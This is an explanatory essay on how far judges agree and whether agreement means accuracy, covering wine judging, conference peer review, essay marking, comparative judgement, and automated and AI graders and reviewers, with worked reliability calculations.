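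*Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (2013) proposes a test that judges pass by giving similar awards to identical wines. The organiser can choose how close the awards must be, and the paper gives the probability of passing each version by chance. Few judges at a major competition passed, and many of those who failed had extensive professional experience in the wine industry. Experience is therefore a poor substitute for testing, but a standard that few people can meet would leave most competitions without enough judges.

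Removing only the worst judges might be more practical. Suppose the tenth of judges whose scores Bodington could not tell from random ones really did score at random. If the average consensus of all pairs was 0.34, consensus among the other judges would be 0.34/0.9², or 0.42. A panel drawn from them would need 13 judges rather than 18 for a reliability of 0.9. Competitions could look for such judges in the scores they already have. Some judges whose scores look random may have unusual tastes, so organisers should check whether a judge scores the same wine consistently before dropping anyone.

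Reviewers' confidence is a weak guide to how well they agree. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that at ICLR 2023, reviews by two people who both called themselves confident correlated at about 0.27, compared with 0.20 for two who did not. By 2025 the figures were 0.20 and 0.16. But the confident pairs agreed no better than reviewers in general, whose reviews correlated at 0.27 in 2023 and 0.22 in 2025, so using only confident reviewers would probably not reduce the number needed.

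### Comparing instead of scoring

In comparative judgement, a judge reads two essays and decides which is better, without grading either. Many judges do this for many pairs, and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale. A judge's leniency doesn't affect the scale, because even a severe judge has to prefer one essay. Personal taste and occasion noise still affect every choice, and only more comparisons can average them out.

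The usual model is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Plackett–Luce model applied to two items at a time. It gives each essay a strength, and

probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Suppose judges compare each pair of three essays 15 times. A beats B 10 times, B beats C 10 times and A beats C 12 times. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, because they give A a 4/6 chance of beating B, B a 2/3 chance of beating C and A a 4/5 chance of beating C. In general, the best-fitting strengths make each essay's expected number of wins equal its actual number, here 22 for A, 15 for B and 8 for C. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well.

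Researchers usually take the logarithm of the strengths, which gives a scale with equal steps. A is then 0.69 above B, and B is 0.69 above C. The model can also rank essays that no judge has compared directly. Even if nobody compared A with C, odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C would imply odds of 4 to 1 for A over C. This lets a school place hundreds of essays on the scale while comparing only a small fraction of the possible pairs.

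The standard measure of reliability takes the variance of the estimated positions on this scale and subtracts the part that comes from estimation error:

reliability = (variance of estimates − average squared standard error) / variance of estimates

If the variance is 4 and the average squared error is 0.4, reliability is 0.9. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues examined 49 assessments in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (2019) and found that reaching a reliability of 0.7 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and reaching 0.9 takes 26 to 37.

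For 100 essays, a reliability of 0.9 therefore requires roughly 1,300 to 1,850 comparisons, each involving two essays. Three trained markers with a rubric could reach the same reliability with 300 readings. Readers like those in the 1966 writing study, who graded on overall impression and agreed at 0.39, would need about 1,400. Comparative judgement takes much more work than marking with a good rubric, unless the comparisons are very quick. It is more attractive for work that is hard to mark with a rubric, or when there is no time to train markers.

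Some systems try to reduce the number of comparisons needed by pairing essays that appear close in quality, since comparing essays of very different quality gives a nearly certain result and adds little information. Pollitt (2012) reported a reliability of 0.96 for children's writing with this approach in *The method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement*. Bramley (2015) found in *Investigating the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* that adaptive pairing inflates the reliability figure.

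Pairing essays that have similar results so far can make judgments look more reliable than they are. Suppose judges compare eight equally good essays by tossing a coin. After the first round, four essays have a win, and the system pairs them with each other because they now look equally strong. After three rounds, one essay has won every time and another has lost every time. The model rates the first especially high because it appears to have beaten strong opponents, and the second especially low because it appears to have lost to weak ones. Luck in the early rounds has spread the ratings out, and the reliability formula counts much of that spread as real variation between essays. A safer check of reliability is to have a second group of judges build the scale again from new comparisons and correlate the two sets of results.

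Quick comparisons could also reduce the time spent on conference reviewing. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that authors who submit papers should rank small sets of short summaries of other papers, so that each paper receives independent judgments from twenty readers. Only the top-ranked papers would get full reviews. They estimate that this would take about 87 working years for the ICLR 2027 submissions, less than half the time spent on the first round of reviews. The proposal depends on whether a short summary gives readers enough information to judge a paper. A faulty proof or a weak baseline may not appear in the summary, and twenty readers could then agree on a ranking that a careful reviewer would reject.

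## Does agreement mean the judgment is right?

Judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. Researchers have compared judges' scores with outside measures such as later citations, college grades and wine prices. Most of the relationships are weak or moderate, even where the judges agreed fairly well.

Disagreement sets a minimum on the number of mistakes. The two NeurIPS committees of 2014 reached opposite decisions on 25.9 per cent of papers. If each paper had one correct decision, one committee was wrong every time they differed, so their average error rate was at least 13 per cent. It could have been much higher, because both may also have been wrong on papers where they agreed, like the reference-counting committees in Cortes and Lawrence's example.

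Cortes and Lawrence also argue that inconsistent mistakes may do less harm than consistent ones. Suppose every conference wrongly rejects half of the good papers it receives. If these mistakes are random, a good paper submitted to three conferences has an 87.5 per cent chance of at least one acceptance. If every conference instead rejects the same half, such as papers on unfashionable topics, those papers never appear at any of them. Random mistakes do harm too, because a poor paper with a 10 per cent chance of acceptance at each conference has a 27 per cent chance of getting into at least one of three, and each submission takes up reviewers' time. Authors do resubmit rejected papers, and at least 427 of the 1,264 that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other venues.

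Favouring papers that reviewers agree on could also exclude influential work. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) reports that heavily cited submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2019 were more likely to have divided scores.

### Later citations of conference papers

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of its 414 accepted papers. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers would not dominate the result. Reviewers had scored each paper's quality, judged yes or no whether it might have a major impact, and rated their confidence in the review.

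| Reviewers' score | Correlation between the two committees | Correlation with citations, accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Potential impact | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The committees agreed most about quality, but the quality score was the weakest predictor of citations. Its correlation with citations has a standard error of about 0.05, so the true correlation could be zero. Reviewers' confidence was the strongest predictor, perhaps because reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use.

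The comparison is biased against the quality score because the conference used that score to choose the papers. If the conference had used only that score, the scores of the accepted quarter would have had about half the standard deviation of all the scores, and this restriction of range weakens any correlation. *ReviewGuard* (2026) gives a similar explanation for its lower correlations among accepted papers than among rejected ones that later appeared elsewhere.

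Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the rejected papers, whose scores had a correlation of 0.22 with citations. If scores predicted citations equally well across their whole range, that figure would imply a correlation of about 0.29 among all submissions and 0.15 among accepted papers. Selection therefore explains about two-fifths of the gap between 0.22 and the 0.05 found among accepted papers. Chance could explain the rest, since it would produce a remaining difference this large about 7 per cent of the time.

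In larger samples, scores do predict the citations of accepted papers, but only slightly. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of 0.09 to 0.10 for NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2023 and 0.12 to 0.19 for ICLR papers from 2018 to 2023. Correcting for selection as above would raise the typical figures to roughly 0.2 for NeurIPS and 0.3 for ICLR.

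Reviewers' inconsistency explains only a little of the remaining weakness in the correlation between scores and citations. An average score with a reliability of 0.55 could correlate with an outside measure at up to √0.55, or 0.74. Dividing the corrected correlations by 0.74 gives about 0.25 to 0.4, the correlation we would expect between citations and the average score from an unlimited number of reviewers. Most of what reviewers agree on therefore seems to have little to do with how often other researchers will cite a paper.

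Measuring the correlation over all submissions would avoid the selection problem, but accepted papers also receive publicity that can raise their citations. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found a rank correlation of 0.46 between scores and citations for everything submitted to ICLR in 2020, but attributed most of it to this publicity. The correlations were small within the accepted and rejected groups.

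Citations are also an imperfect test of quality. They depend on how popular a field is and how well known the authors are, and they don't measure a paper's use in industry or public policy. Reviewers were not trying to predict citations, which is why NeurIPS asked about impact separately. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that ICLR scores did not track papers' later effect on the direction of research, and suggests that reviewers may select for rigour, immediate contribution and fit with the conference. By those criteria, a paper with a careful proof may deserve a high score even if nobody builds on it.

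Authors may predict citations better than reviewers do. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rank their own submissions to ICML in 2023, then counted citations over 16 months. The table compares each author's highest- and lowest-ranked papers, first by the author's own ranking and then by the reviewers' final scores.

| | Accepted: highest | Accepted: lowest | Rejected: highest | Rejected: lowest |
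|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Reviewers' scores | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Among accepted papers, the authors' advantage over reviewers depends on a single paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and reviewers scored below the authors' other submissions. The comparison includes 280 authors, so that paper adds about 3.5 citations to its group's average. Without it, the higher- and lower-ranked papers would average about 24 and 14 citations by the authors' rankings, and about 26 and 14 by the reviewers' scores. Authors did clearly better than reviewers on rejected papers, though they may also have promoted their favourites more.

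### Essay marks and college grades

Essay marks correlate more strongly with later results. *Validity of SAT® Essay Scores for Predicting First-Year Grades* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019) followed 183,460 students at 171 American colleges who had taken the optional essay in the SAT, a college admissions test. Two trained raters had scored each essay for reading, analysis and writing. Together, the three scores correlated at 0.25 with average first-year grades and at 0.20 with grades in first-semester writing courses. Adjusting for the narrower range of students who enrol at each college raised these correlations to 0.45 and 0.35.

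The essay added little to predictions of writing-course grades. High school grades and the SAT's reading and writing score together correlated with those grades at 0.45, and adding the essay raised this to 0.47. For students whose best language was not English, the essay raised the correlation with English and writing grades by more, 0.11. But the sample included only 3,102 such students, an average of 18 per college, and Marini and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for each college. With so few students at each, adding three more scores would improve the apparent prediction by chance.

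A correlation of 0.35 could still reflect a close relationship between the abilities that the essay and the course measure. Both measurements are noisy, since a student writes one essay on one topic and a single teacher may set the course grade. If each had a reliability of 0.5, the correlation without noise would be 0.35/0.5, or 0.70. That reliability is plausible for the essay, because two grades for different essays by the same student in the ASAP collection would probably correlate at about 0.51, but it is a guess for the course grade.

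Combining an essay with multiple-choice writing questions may work better. ETS's *Placement Validity of a Prototype SAT With an Essay* used data from 21 English courses at 17 colleges. Combined essay and multiple-choice writing scores appeared to predict first-year composition grades better than SAT verbal scores did, but the comparison does not show how much the essay contributed.

Markers can also agree because they share a bias. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* describes an experiment with 45 essays, five for each combination of three quality levels and three lengths. Length affected participants' ratings even though every length group had the same mix of quality levels. The standardised effect of length was 0.94, compared with 4.52 for quality. The experiment may underestimate the influence of length, because expert scores defined the quality levels. If length also biased those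 scores, some of its effect would be counted as an effect of quality.

### Price and blind wine ratings

*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed about 6,000 ratings from 17 tastings in the United States. The 506 volunteers tasted wines costing from $1.65 to $150 a bottle and rated each as bad, okay, good or great. Neither the tasters nor the people serving knew what the wines were.

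Untrained tasters liked expensive wines slightly less. On a 100-point scale, the fitted model predicts that they would score a wine 4 points lower than one costing a tenth as much. Tasters with some wine training, 12 per cent of the total, would score it 7 points higher, though the evidence that their ratings rose with price at all is weak (*p* = 0.095). The evidence that the two groups differed is stronger (*p* = 0.015). Price and training together explained only about 0.5 per cent of the variation in ratings, so price was nearly useless for predicting whether any one person would like a wine.

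Goldstein and colleagues cite several studies in which experts' ratings rose with price, including Landon and Smith (1997) and Lecocq and Visser (2006). Expert ratings therefore help predict a wine's price, but this is weak evidence that they measure how good it tastes. Critics can influence prices, as Hadj Ali and colleagues (2007) found for Robert Parker's ratings of Bordeaux. Prices can also influence ratings when tasting is not blind, because people enjoy the same wine more when they think it is expensive.

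Roman Weil's experiments compared experts' opinions with those of ordinary drinkers more directly. In 2001 Weil gave tasters three glasses of wine, two from one vintage and one from another. The critic Robert Parker had rated one vintage very highly and the other as average or worse. Tasters picked out the odd glass 41 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Those who succeeded were about as likely to prefer the lower-rated vintage as the higher-rated one.

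The second result is less damaging to Parker than it appears. If some tasters could always tell the wines apart and the rest guessed, the 41 per cent success rate means that only about 12 per cent could tell them apart. Nearly three-quarters of the successful tasters were then lucky guessers, whose preferences are uninformative. Even if every taster who could tell the wines apart agreed with Parker, only about 64 per cent of the successful group would have preferred the good vintage. The first result is stronger evidence because it suggests that most drinkers could not detect the difference.

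Expert wine judges aren't trying to match a wine's price or the average drinker's enjoyment, so neither is a correct answer to check their scores against. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that experts and ordinary drinkers like different wines. If so, a medal can be a good guide for people with trained palates but a poor one for everyone else, even when the judges agree closely.

### Are judges who agree with others more accurate?

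In fields with correct answers, judges who agree more with their colleagues tend to be right more often. The accounting researcher Alison Ashton found this in 1985 for sales forecasts and audit judgments. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, explain why it should hold for yes-or-no decisions. If one judge is right with probability *p*, a colleague is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

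probability of agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Suppose a colleague is right 80 per cent of the time. A judge who is right 90 per cent of the time will agree with the colleague on 74 per cent of cases, and a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time will agree on 56 per cent. If the colleague is right only 30 per cent of the time, the better judge will agree less often than the worse one, on 34 per cent of cases compared with 46 per cent. Agreement therefore identifies good judges only if the people they are compared with are right more often than not.

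Kurvers and colleagues compared each person's average agreement with the others to that person's accuracy in four sets of decisions. The rank correlation was 0.56 for 101 radiologists reading mammograms, 0.83 for 40 dermatologists diagnosing skin lesions, and 0.84 both for 90 geopolitical forecasters and for 99 people guessing which of two cities was larger. The relationship disappeared in cases where most people were wrong.

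People who share a rule of thumb can agree and still be wrong. In *The relation between consensus and accuracy in low-to-moderate accuracy tasks* (Davis, 2000), auditors estimated how often various accounting errors occur in three industries. For manufacturing, auditors who agreed more were more accurate. For banking, this held only for auditors with more than three years of experience in the industry. Those with less experience seem to have relied on the error rates they knew from manufacturing, so they agreed on inaccurate estimates.

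Confidence is not a reliable sign that a shared judgment is right. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people who had answered separately and took the answer of whichever was more confident. The chosen answers were more accurate than those of the better member of the pair when most people were right, but less accurate when most were wrong. People were more confident in answers that others shared, whether or not those answers were correct.

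These results apply only partly to essays, papers and wines. In the first section's model of scores, the judges who agree most with the others have scores that follow shared quality most closely. But in the 1961 study of essay readers, which found five schools of thought, selecting for agreement would probably favour readers from the largest school. Whether that made the grades more accurate would depend on whether that school valued the right things, which agreement cannot show.

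### Spotting bad work and ranking good work

Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewing in 2014 was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers." Similarly, grant reviewers and wine judges are more consistent about weak entries than strong ones. The pattern is similar in the SAT data, where average first-year grades rose by about 0.21 for each extra point between writing scores of 3 and 7, but by only 0.12 between 7 and 8.

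Judges may really be better at recognizing bad work than excellent work, because one serious fault, such as an incorrect proof or a wine that has turned to vinegar, can be enough to condemn an item, while judging excellence means weighing several merits against each other.

The same pattern can also appear when judges are equally good at both tasks, because good items may be closer together in quality than bad ones. Suppose a judge's scores contain random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, for weak and strong papers alike. The judge will rank two weak papers correctly 92 per cent of the time if their true quality differs by 2 points, but will rank two strong papers that differ by half a point correctly only 64 per cent of the time.

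Selective competitions also seem much better at recognising poor entries than good ones, because most entries should lose. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of ICLR 2027, which accepts 32 per cent of papers, the conference accepts 58.5 per cent of the papers that belong in the top 32 per cent and rejects about 80 per cent of the others, although the simulated reviewers are equally noisy about all papers. Random selection would accept 32 per cent of the first group and reject 68 per cent of the second, so in both cases the conference gets about 39 per cent of the way from chance to perfection.

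Real ICLR ratings also bunched together between 2023 and 2025, which made the papers harder to rank. The share of papers with an average rating of 6 or more, just above the acceptance threshold, fell from 21 to 13 per cent. Arbuzov and colleagues cannot tell whether outstanding papers became rarer or reviewers became more reluctant to give high ratings, so the bunched scores do not prove that the papers were similar in merit.

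Bunching is a poor explanation for the weak link with citations, because successful papers vary widely in how often they are cited. In the ICML sample, the average paper had about 15 citations and the most cited had 979. If reviewers could foresee influence, they should easily be able to tell the best papers apart, unless much of the difference between them comes from luck.

The citation evidence also does not consistently support the claim that reviewers are worse at ranking good papers. At ICML in 2023, the citation gap between higher- and lower-scored papers was larger among accepted papers than among rejected ones, though neither gap was statistically significant. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) ranked 126 papers by their human review scores. The top ten included 5 of the 13 most-cited papers, compared with about one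 expected by chance. Publicity from acceptance may have raised some of these papers' citation counts, but the result would be hard to explain if reviewers could not recognise good work at all.

A better test would compare how much independent judges' scores for the same item vary when the item is weak, average or strong, using a scale with room above the best items and below the worst. If judges are worse at assessing good work, their scores should vary more for a strong item than for a weak one, but if strong items are just close in quality, the scores should vary about equally for both.

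## Can a machine agree with human judges better than they agree with one another?

It can, and for school essays it already does. In ASAP 2.0, a large collection of American students' essays, two human markers agree at a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.745, while the best automatic graders agree with the human grades at 0.78 to 0.80. To do this, a grader only has to predict the grade that markers give on average, which doesn't require judging writing better than a careful person does. In some tests, AI reviewers of research papers agree with a human reviewer about as well as a second human would. But AI reviewers make many of the same errors as one another, so a panel of them probably adds less information than a panel of people.

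### Predicting the average marker

Suppose two markers' grades correlate at 0.70. A machine whose grades exactly equalled shared quality would correlate with either marker at √0.70, or about 0.84, by the square-root rule from the first section.

An example shows why the machine agrees with a marker more closely than a second marker does. Suppose a large panel would give an essay an average grade of 4. Marker A likes its style and gives it 5, while marker B is tired and gives it 3. The markers differ by two grades, but a machine that predicts 4 differs from each of them by only one.

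A machine can learn this average from ordinary, noisy grades. Its developers fit it to thousands of essays marked by many different people, choosing the settings that minimize its squared errors. An essay contains no information about whether its marker will be tired or severe, so the best prediction is the average grade for essays like it. The machine can also give the same essay the same grade every time, which removes occasion noise from its grades.

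A machine that correlates with a marker at 0.70 follows shared quality as closely as one marker does. If it correlates at 0.75, we divide by 0.84, a single marker's correlation with shared quality, to get the machine's own correlation with shared quality, about 0.90. The average of two markers' grades would have only a slightly higher correlation. But if markers all favour long essays, a machine can also get closer to their grades by counting words.

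*Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) illustrated the limit with 10,000 simulated responses. The simulated raters' scores correlated at 0.65 with one another and at 0.80 with those of a nearly perfect machine. A machine that explained only 65 per cent of the variance in the true scores still correlated at 0.69 with a rater, so it also agreed with the raters better than they agreed with one another.

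Real machines can come close to the limit on short answers. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, analysed a question on an English test for schoolchildren that asked them to describe a picture for up to two points. Two human raters' scores correlated at 0.823, and the machine's scores had an estimated correlation of 0.993 with the average of an unlimited number of raters. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.90 between the machine and one rater. They chose this question because the machine did well on it. A two-point description also leaves less room for judgment than an essay.

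### From word counts to language models

Automatic essay grading began with Project Essay Grade, which Ellis Page introduced in 1966. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* that the system used linear regression to predict human grades from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Later systems, including e-rater from the testing organisation ETS, used machine learning and a larger set of linguistic features. They agreed well with human markers on the kinds of essay they had been trained on, but often struggled with other topics and genres.

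These systems attracted wide attention in 2012, the year of the ASAP competition. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared commercial grading systems on the ASAP essays and found, as Inside Higher Ed reported, that these could produce scores similar to those of human graders. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disputes this. In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024), he objects that the study never defined the writing ability it was measuring, and that half of its samples were one-paragraph answers.

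*Automated essay scoring and NAPLAN* objects that, in the four sets where the machines did best, the study used the higher of the two markers' grades as the reference grade, and so scored machines and people by different formulas. If any two markers correlate at 0.70 and grades follow a normal distribution, a third marker will correlate at 0.74 with the higher of the first two grades and at 0.76 with their average. A machine no better than that third marker would therefore appear to agree with the markers better than they agree with each other.

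More recent systems have done well on the same essays without training on their grades. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) reports that a group of language-model agents, working from instructions and a few examples, had an average QWK of 0.638 on one ASAP set of narrative essays and 0.663 on the other. Both scores were higher than the agreement between human markers. A model trained on ASAP grades reached 0.749 and 0.658 on the same two sets. These figures appear to be averages over separate aspects of each essay, and markers usually agree less on those aspects than on the overall grade.

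Li and colleagues gathered 65 studies of language models as essay graders, published between 2022 and August 2025, and found QWKs from 0.00 to 0.97. This range is hard to interpret without knowing how closely human markers agreed on the same essays. A QWK of 0.60 is poor if two markers agree at 0.85, which puts the limit at 0.92, but excellent if they agree at 0.40, which puts the limit at 0.63.

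*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) provides a better comparison. Eighteen models with downloadable weights graded 1,000 ASAP 2.0 essays using the official rubric, without seeing any graded examples. Four proprietary models graded the first 50 essays.

| Grader | QWK with human grades |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, the weakest model | 0.268 |
| GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model | 0.604 |
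| Essay length alone, calibrated on 100 graded essays | 0.688 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (50 essays) | 0.734 |
| A second human marker | 0.745 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (50 essays) | 0.748 |
| Three models plus essay length, calibrated on 100 graded essays | 0.758 |
| Models trained on ASAP 2.0 grades | 0.78–0.80 |
| Square-root limit | 0.86 |

Fifty essays are too few to rank Fable 5.1 against a human marker, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.588 to 0.853. The trained models score above human agreement but below the limit. The figures for human agreement and the trained models come from other research on the same collection.

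The combination of three models and essay length shows how little judgment a machine may need in order to match a second marker. Rangel and Davalos calculated a score for each essay and used cut-points to turn it into a grade. In one of their fits,

score = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average grade from the three models) + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

For an essay of 610 words that all three models graded 3, this gives about 3.7. The cut-points were 3.43 for a grade of 4 and 4.08 for a 5, so the essay received a 4. Its length raised the grade above the models' 3 and, in this case, brought it closer to the human grade of 5.

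The uncalibrated models bunched their grades in the middle of the scale. Essays that human markers graded 6 received an average of 4.00 from the models. Some bunching is correct, because an essay graded 6 often had a generous marker. With human agreement of 0.745 and an average grade of 2.9, a perfect predictor of the quality that markers agree on would give these essays about 5.2. Marker noise therefore explains less than half of the two-grade gap.

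### When is a machine good enough?

Testing organisations usually follow a rule that David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer proposed in 2012. Casabianca and colleagues describe its three main requirements:

- The machine's QWK or correlation with human grades should be at least 0.70. The square of 0.70 is 0.49, so the machine then accounts for about half of the variation in the grades.
- Its agreement with a human marker should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two markers.
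- The machine's average grade should differ from the human average by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

Texas, which combines machine and human scoring in its state school exams, also uses QWK. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* lists QWK and exact agreement among its evaluation measures.

The first two requirements depend on the markers as well as the machine. If two markers correlate at 0.45, even a perfect predictor of shared quality would correlate with each of them at only 0.67 and fail the first requirement. A weaker machine can also look better than a stronger one. Suppose one machine correlates at 0.76 with markers who agree at 0.85, and another correlates at 0.72 with markers who agree at 0.65. Both pass, and the first has the higher correlation with its markers. But dividing each machine's correlation by the square root of its markers' agreement gives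 a correlation with shared quality of 0.82 for the first and 0.89 for the second.

Subtracting human-human agreement from machine-human agreement does not solve the problem, because the difference still depends on the raters. When Loukina and colleagues tested a single simulated machine against different groups of raters, its advantage over a second rater ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, although its scores never changed.

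They recommend a measure called the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which compares the machine with the "true" score, meaning the average that an unlimited number of raters would give. Nobody can observe that average for a particular essay, but two grades per essay are enough to estimate how far the machine is from it overall:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between machine and true score) / (variance of true scores)

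Suppose human grades have a variance of 1 and the average squared gap between two markers is 0.60. Each marker contributes half of that gap, so one marker's error variance is 0.30 and the variance of the true scores is 1 − 0.30, or 0.70. If the average squared gap between the machine and a marker is 0.44, the marker's error accounts for 0.30 and the machine's for 0.14. The machine's PRMSE is 1 − 0.14/0.70, or 0.80. The same calculation for a human marker gives 1 − 0.30/0.70, or 0.57, so this machine predicts the true score better than one marker does.

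In the simulation, PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82 for a machine whose correct value was 0.80. The uncorrected share of variance the machine explained ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, depending on the raters.

PRMSE needs a lot of data. Loukina and colleagues recommend that two people score at least 1,000 responses, or 500 if their scores correlate above 0.65. With 100 responses and raters who agreed poorly, some estimates were around 1.6, although the maximum is 1. PRMSE also has no accepted pass mark and can conflict with the older measures. Casabianca and colleagues mention one test question for which PRMSE was only 0.25 even though QWK was 0.86.

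The correction also assumes that raters' errors are random, so a machine that shares a bias with every rater can still have a high PRMSE.

### Length and nonsense

Perelman argues that agreement on short timed essays, whether between two people or between a person and a machine, depends largely on length. The ASAP 2.0 results give this some support. Human grades had a rank correlation of 0.73 with essay length, and length alone predicted them almost as well as a second marker did.

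Longer essays may score higher partly because they are better. Students who write fluently tend to write both more and better in the time allowed, and a fully developed argument takes space. In the experiment described in the previous section, quality affected human ratings nearly five times as much as length did.

Language models' grades depend less on essay length than human markers' grades do. In the tests by Rangel and Davalos, the typical model's grades had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with length. After allowing for length, the correlation between the model's grades and human grades was still 0.36, so the model's grades also reflected something else that markers value. The typical model graded the shortest fifth of essays about half a grade higher than human markers did, and the longest fifth about three-quarters of a grade lower.

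If markers overrate length, the model is right in some of the cases where it differs from them, but those cases still lower its QWK. If the longer essays really are better, the model is missing some of what makes them good. Measuring agreement with human grades can't show which explanation is correct, but comparing grades for essays that differ in length but not in quality could.

Perelman's other objection is that machines give high scores to nonsense. With Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, he wrote a program called BABEL, which turns a keyword such as "privacy" into a complete but meaningless essay. NEPC explains that essay-grading software cannot understand meaning as people do, so it counts substitutes for good writing, such as long sentences and unusual words. BABEL's essays contain many of these. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, criticizes ETS's grader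 on these grounds.

Students cannot run BABEL in an examination hall, and a human marker who also reads the essay would notice the nonsense. This makes a machine easier to defend as a second marker than as the only one, because students could still learn to pad their essays with long words. Modern language models use far more of a text than the features BABEL exploits, but a high QWK on ordinary essays is not evidence that a model would reject nonsense, because those essays contain hardly any. Examination boards need to test for this separately, with essays that people have written to fool the machine.

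### AI reviewers of research papers

Yixing Jiang and Andrew Ng built an AI reviewer, often called the Stanford agentic reviewer, that searches for related work and then scores a paper on seven aspects, such as originality and soundness. *Tech Overview* explains that they used 150 submissions to ICLR 2025 to find the weighting of these scores that best predicted human ratings. On another 147 submissions, the AI's overall score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with one human reviewer's score, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers.

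Jiang and Ng conclude that the system is approaching human-level performance. The result suggests that it predicts a reviewer's score about as well as another reviewer would, although with 147 papers the margin of error is about ±0.13. But human reviewers agree so little that this is a low standard. The square-root limit is 0.64, so a much better predictor is possible.

Human scores predict which papers a conference accepts better than AI scores do. When one accepted and one rejected paper were picked at random, the AI score was higher for the accepted paper 75 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for a single human score. Jiang and Ng point out that the comparison favours the human reviewer, whose score helped determine the decision.

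The same advantage affects other comparisons. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) gave one language model several reviewing personalities, such as a theorist and an empiricist, and had it combine their reviews into a decision. The model's decision matched the conference's on 81.8 per cent of 1,963 ICLR papers, compared with 83.9 per cent for the average human reviewer. Rejecting every paper would have matched the conference's decision on about 55 per cent.

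Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied reviews submitted to ICLR 2026. A detector classified 21 per cent of the 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. Among 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI review, the average human score ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82 per cent of the time, while the average AI score did so 71 per cent of the time. Part of this gap probably arises because the human average usually included more reviews. The people who submitted AI-written reviews may have chosen the scores themselves.

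AI reviewers seem especially poor at picking out the best papers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had three models review 300 ICLR papers, divided equally among orals, posters and rejections. All three gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none scored orals significantly above posters. Human reviewers did, with median scores of 6.5 for orals and 5.33 for posters, but the conference used those scores when it chose the orals. At NeurIPS in 2021, two human committees agreed on hardly any orals and spotlights, so the models may have failed at a task that a second set of human reviewers would also find difficult.

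### Are the criticisms any good?

Scores and decisions are poor evidence of whether a review is useful. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, therefore had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, then whether it gave enough evidence.

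| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well-evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewer of each paper, but a larger share of its criticisms met all three standards. The comparison favored the humans, because the scientists picked the best human reviewer after reading the reviews.

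The instructions may have helped the AI reviewers, though, by limiting them to five criticisms per paper and requiring them to support each with quotations. Human reviewers made nearly nine on average, including minor corrections that would count as insignificant. In total, the top-rated human reviewers produced about twice as many criticisms that met all three standards as GPT-5.2 did. An author who wants a complete list of problems might still prefer the human review.

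The scientists also disagreed with one another. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86 per cent of the time, but most criticisms were correct, so chance would produce much of that agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. Averaging over hundreds of criticisms makes the comparison between reviewers more dependable than any single rating.

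### Rewriting a paper to please the reviewer

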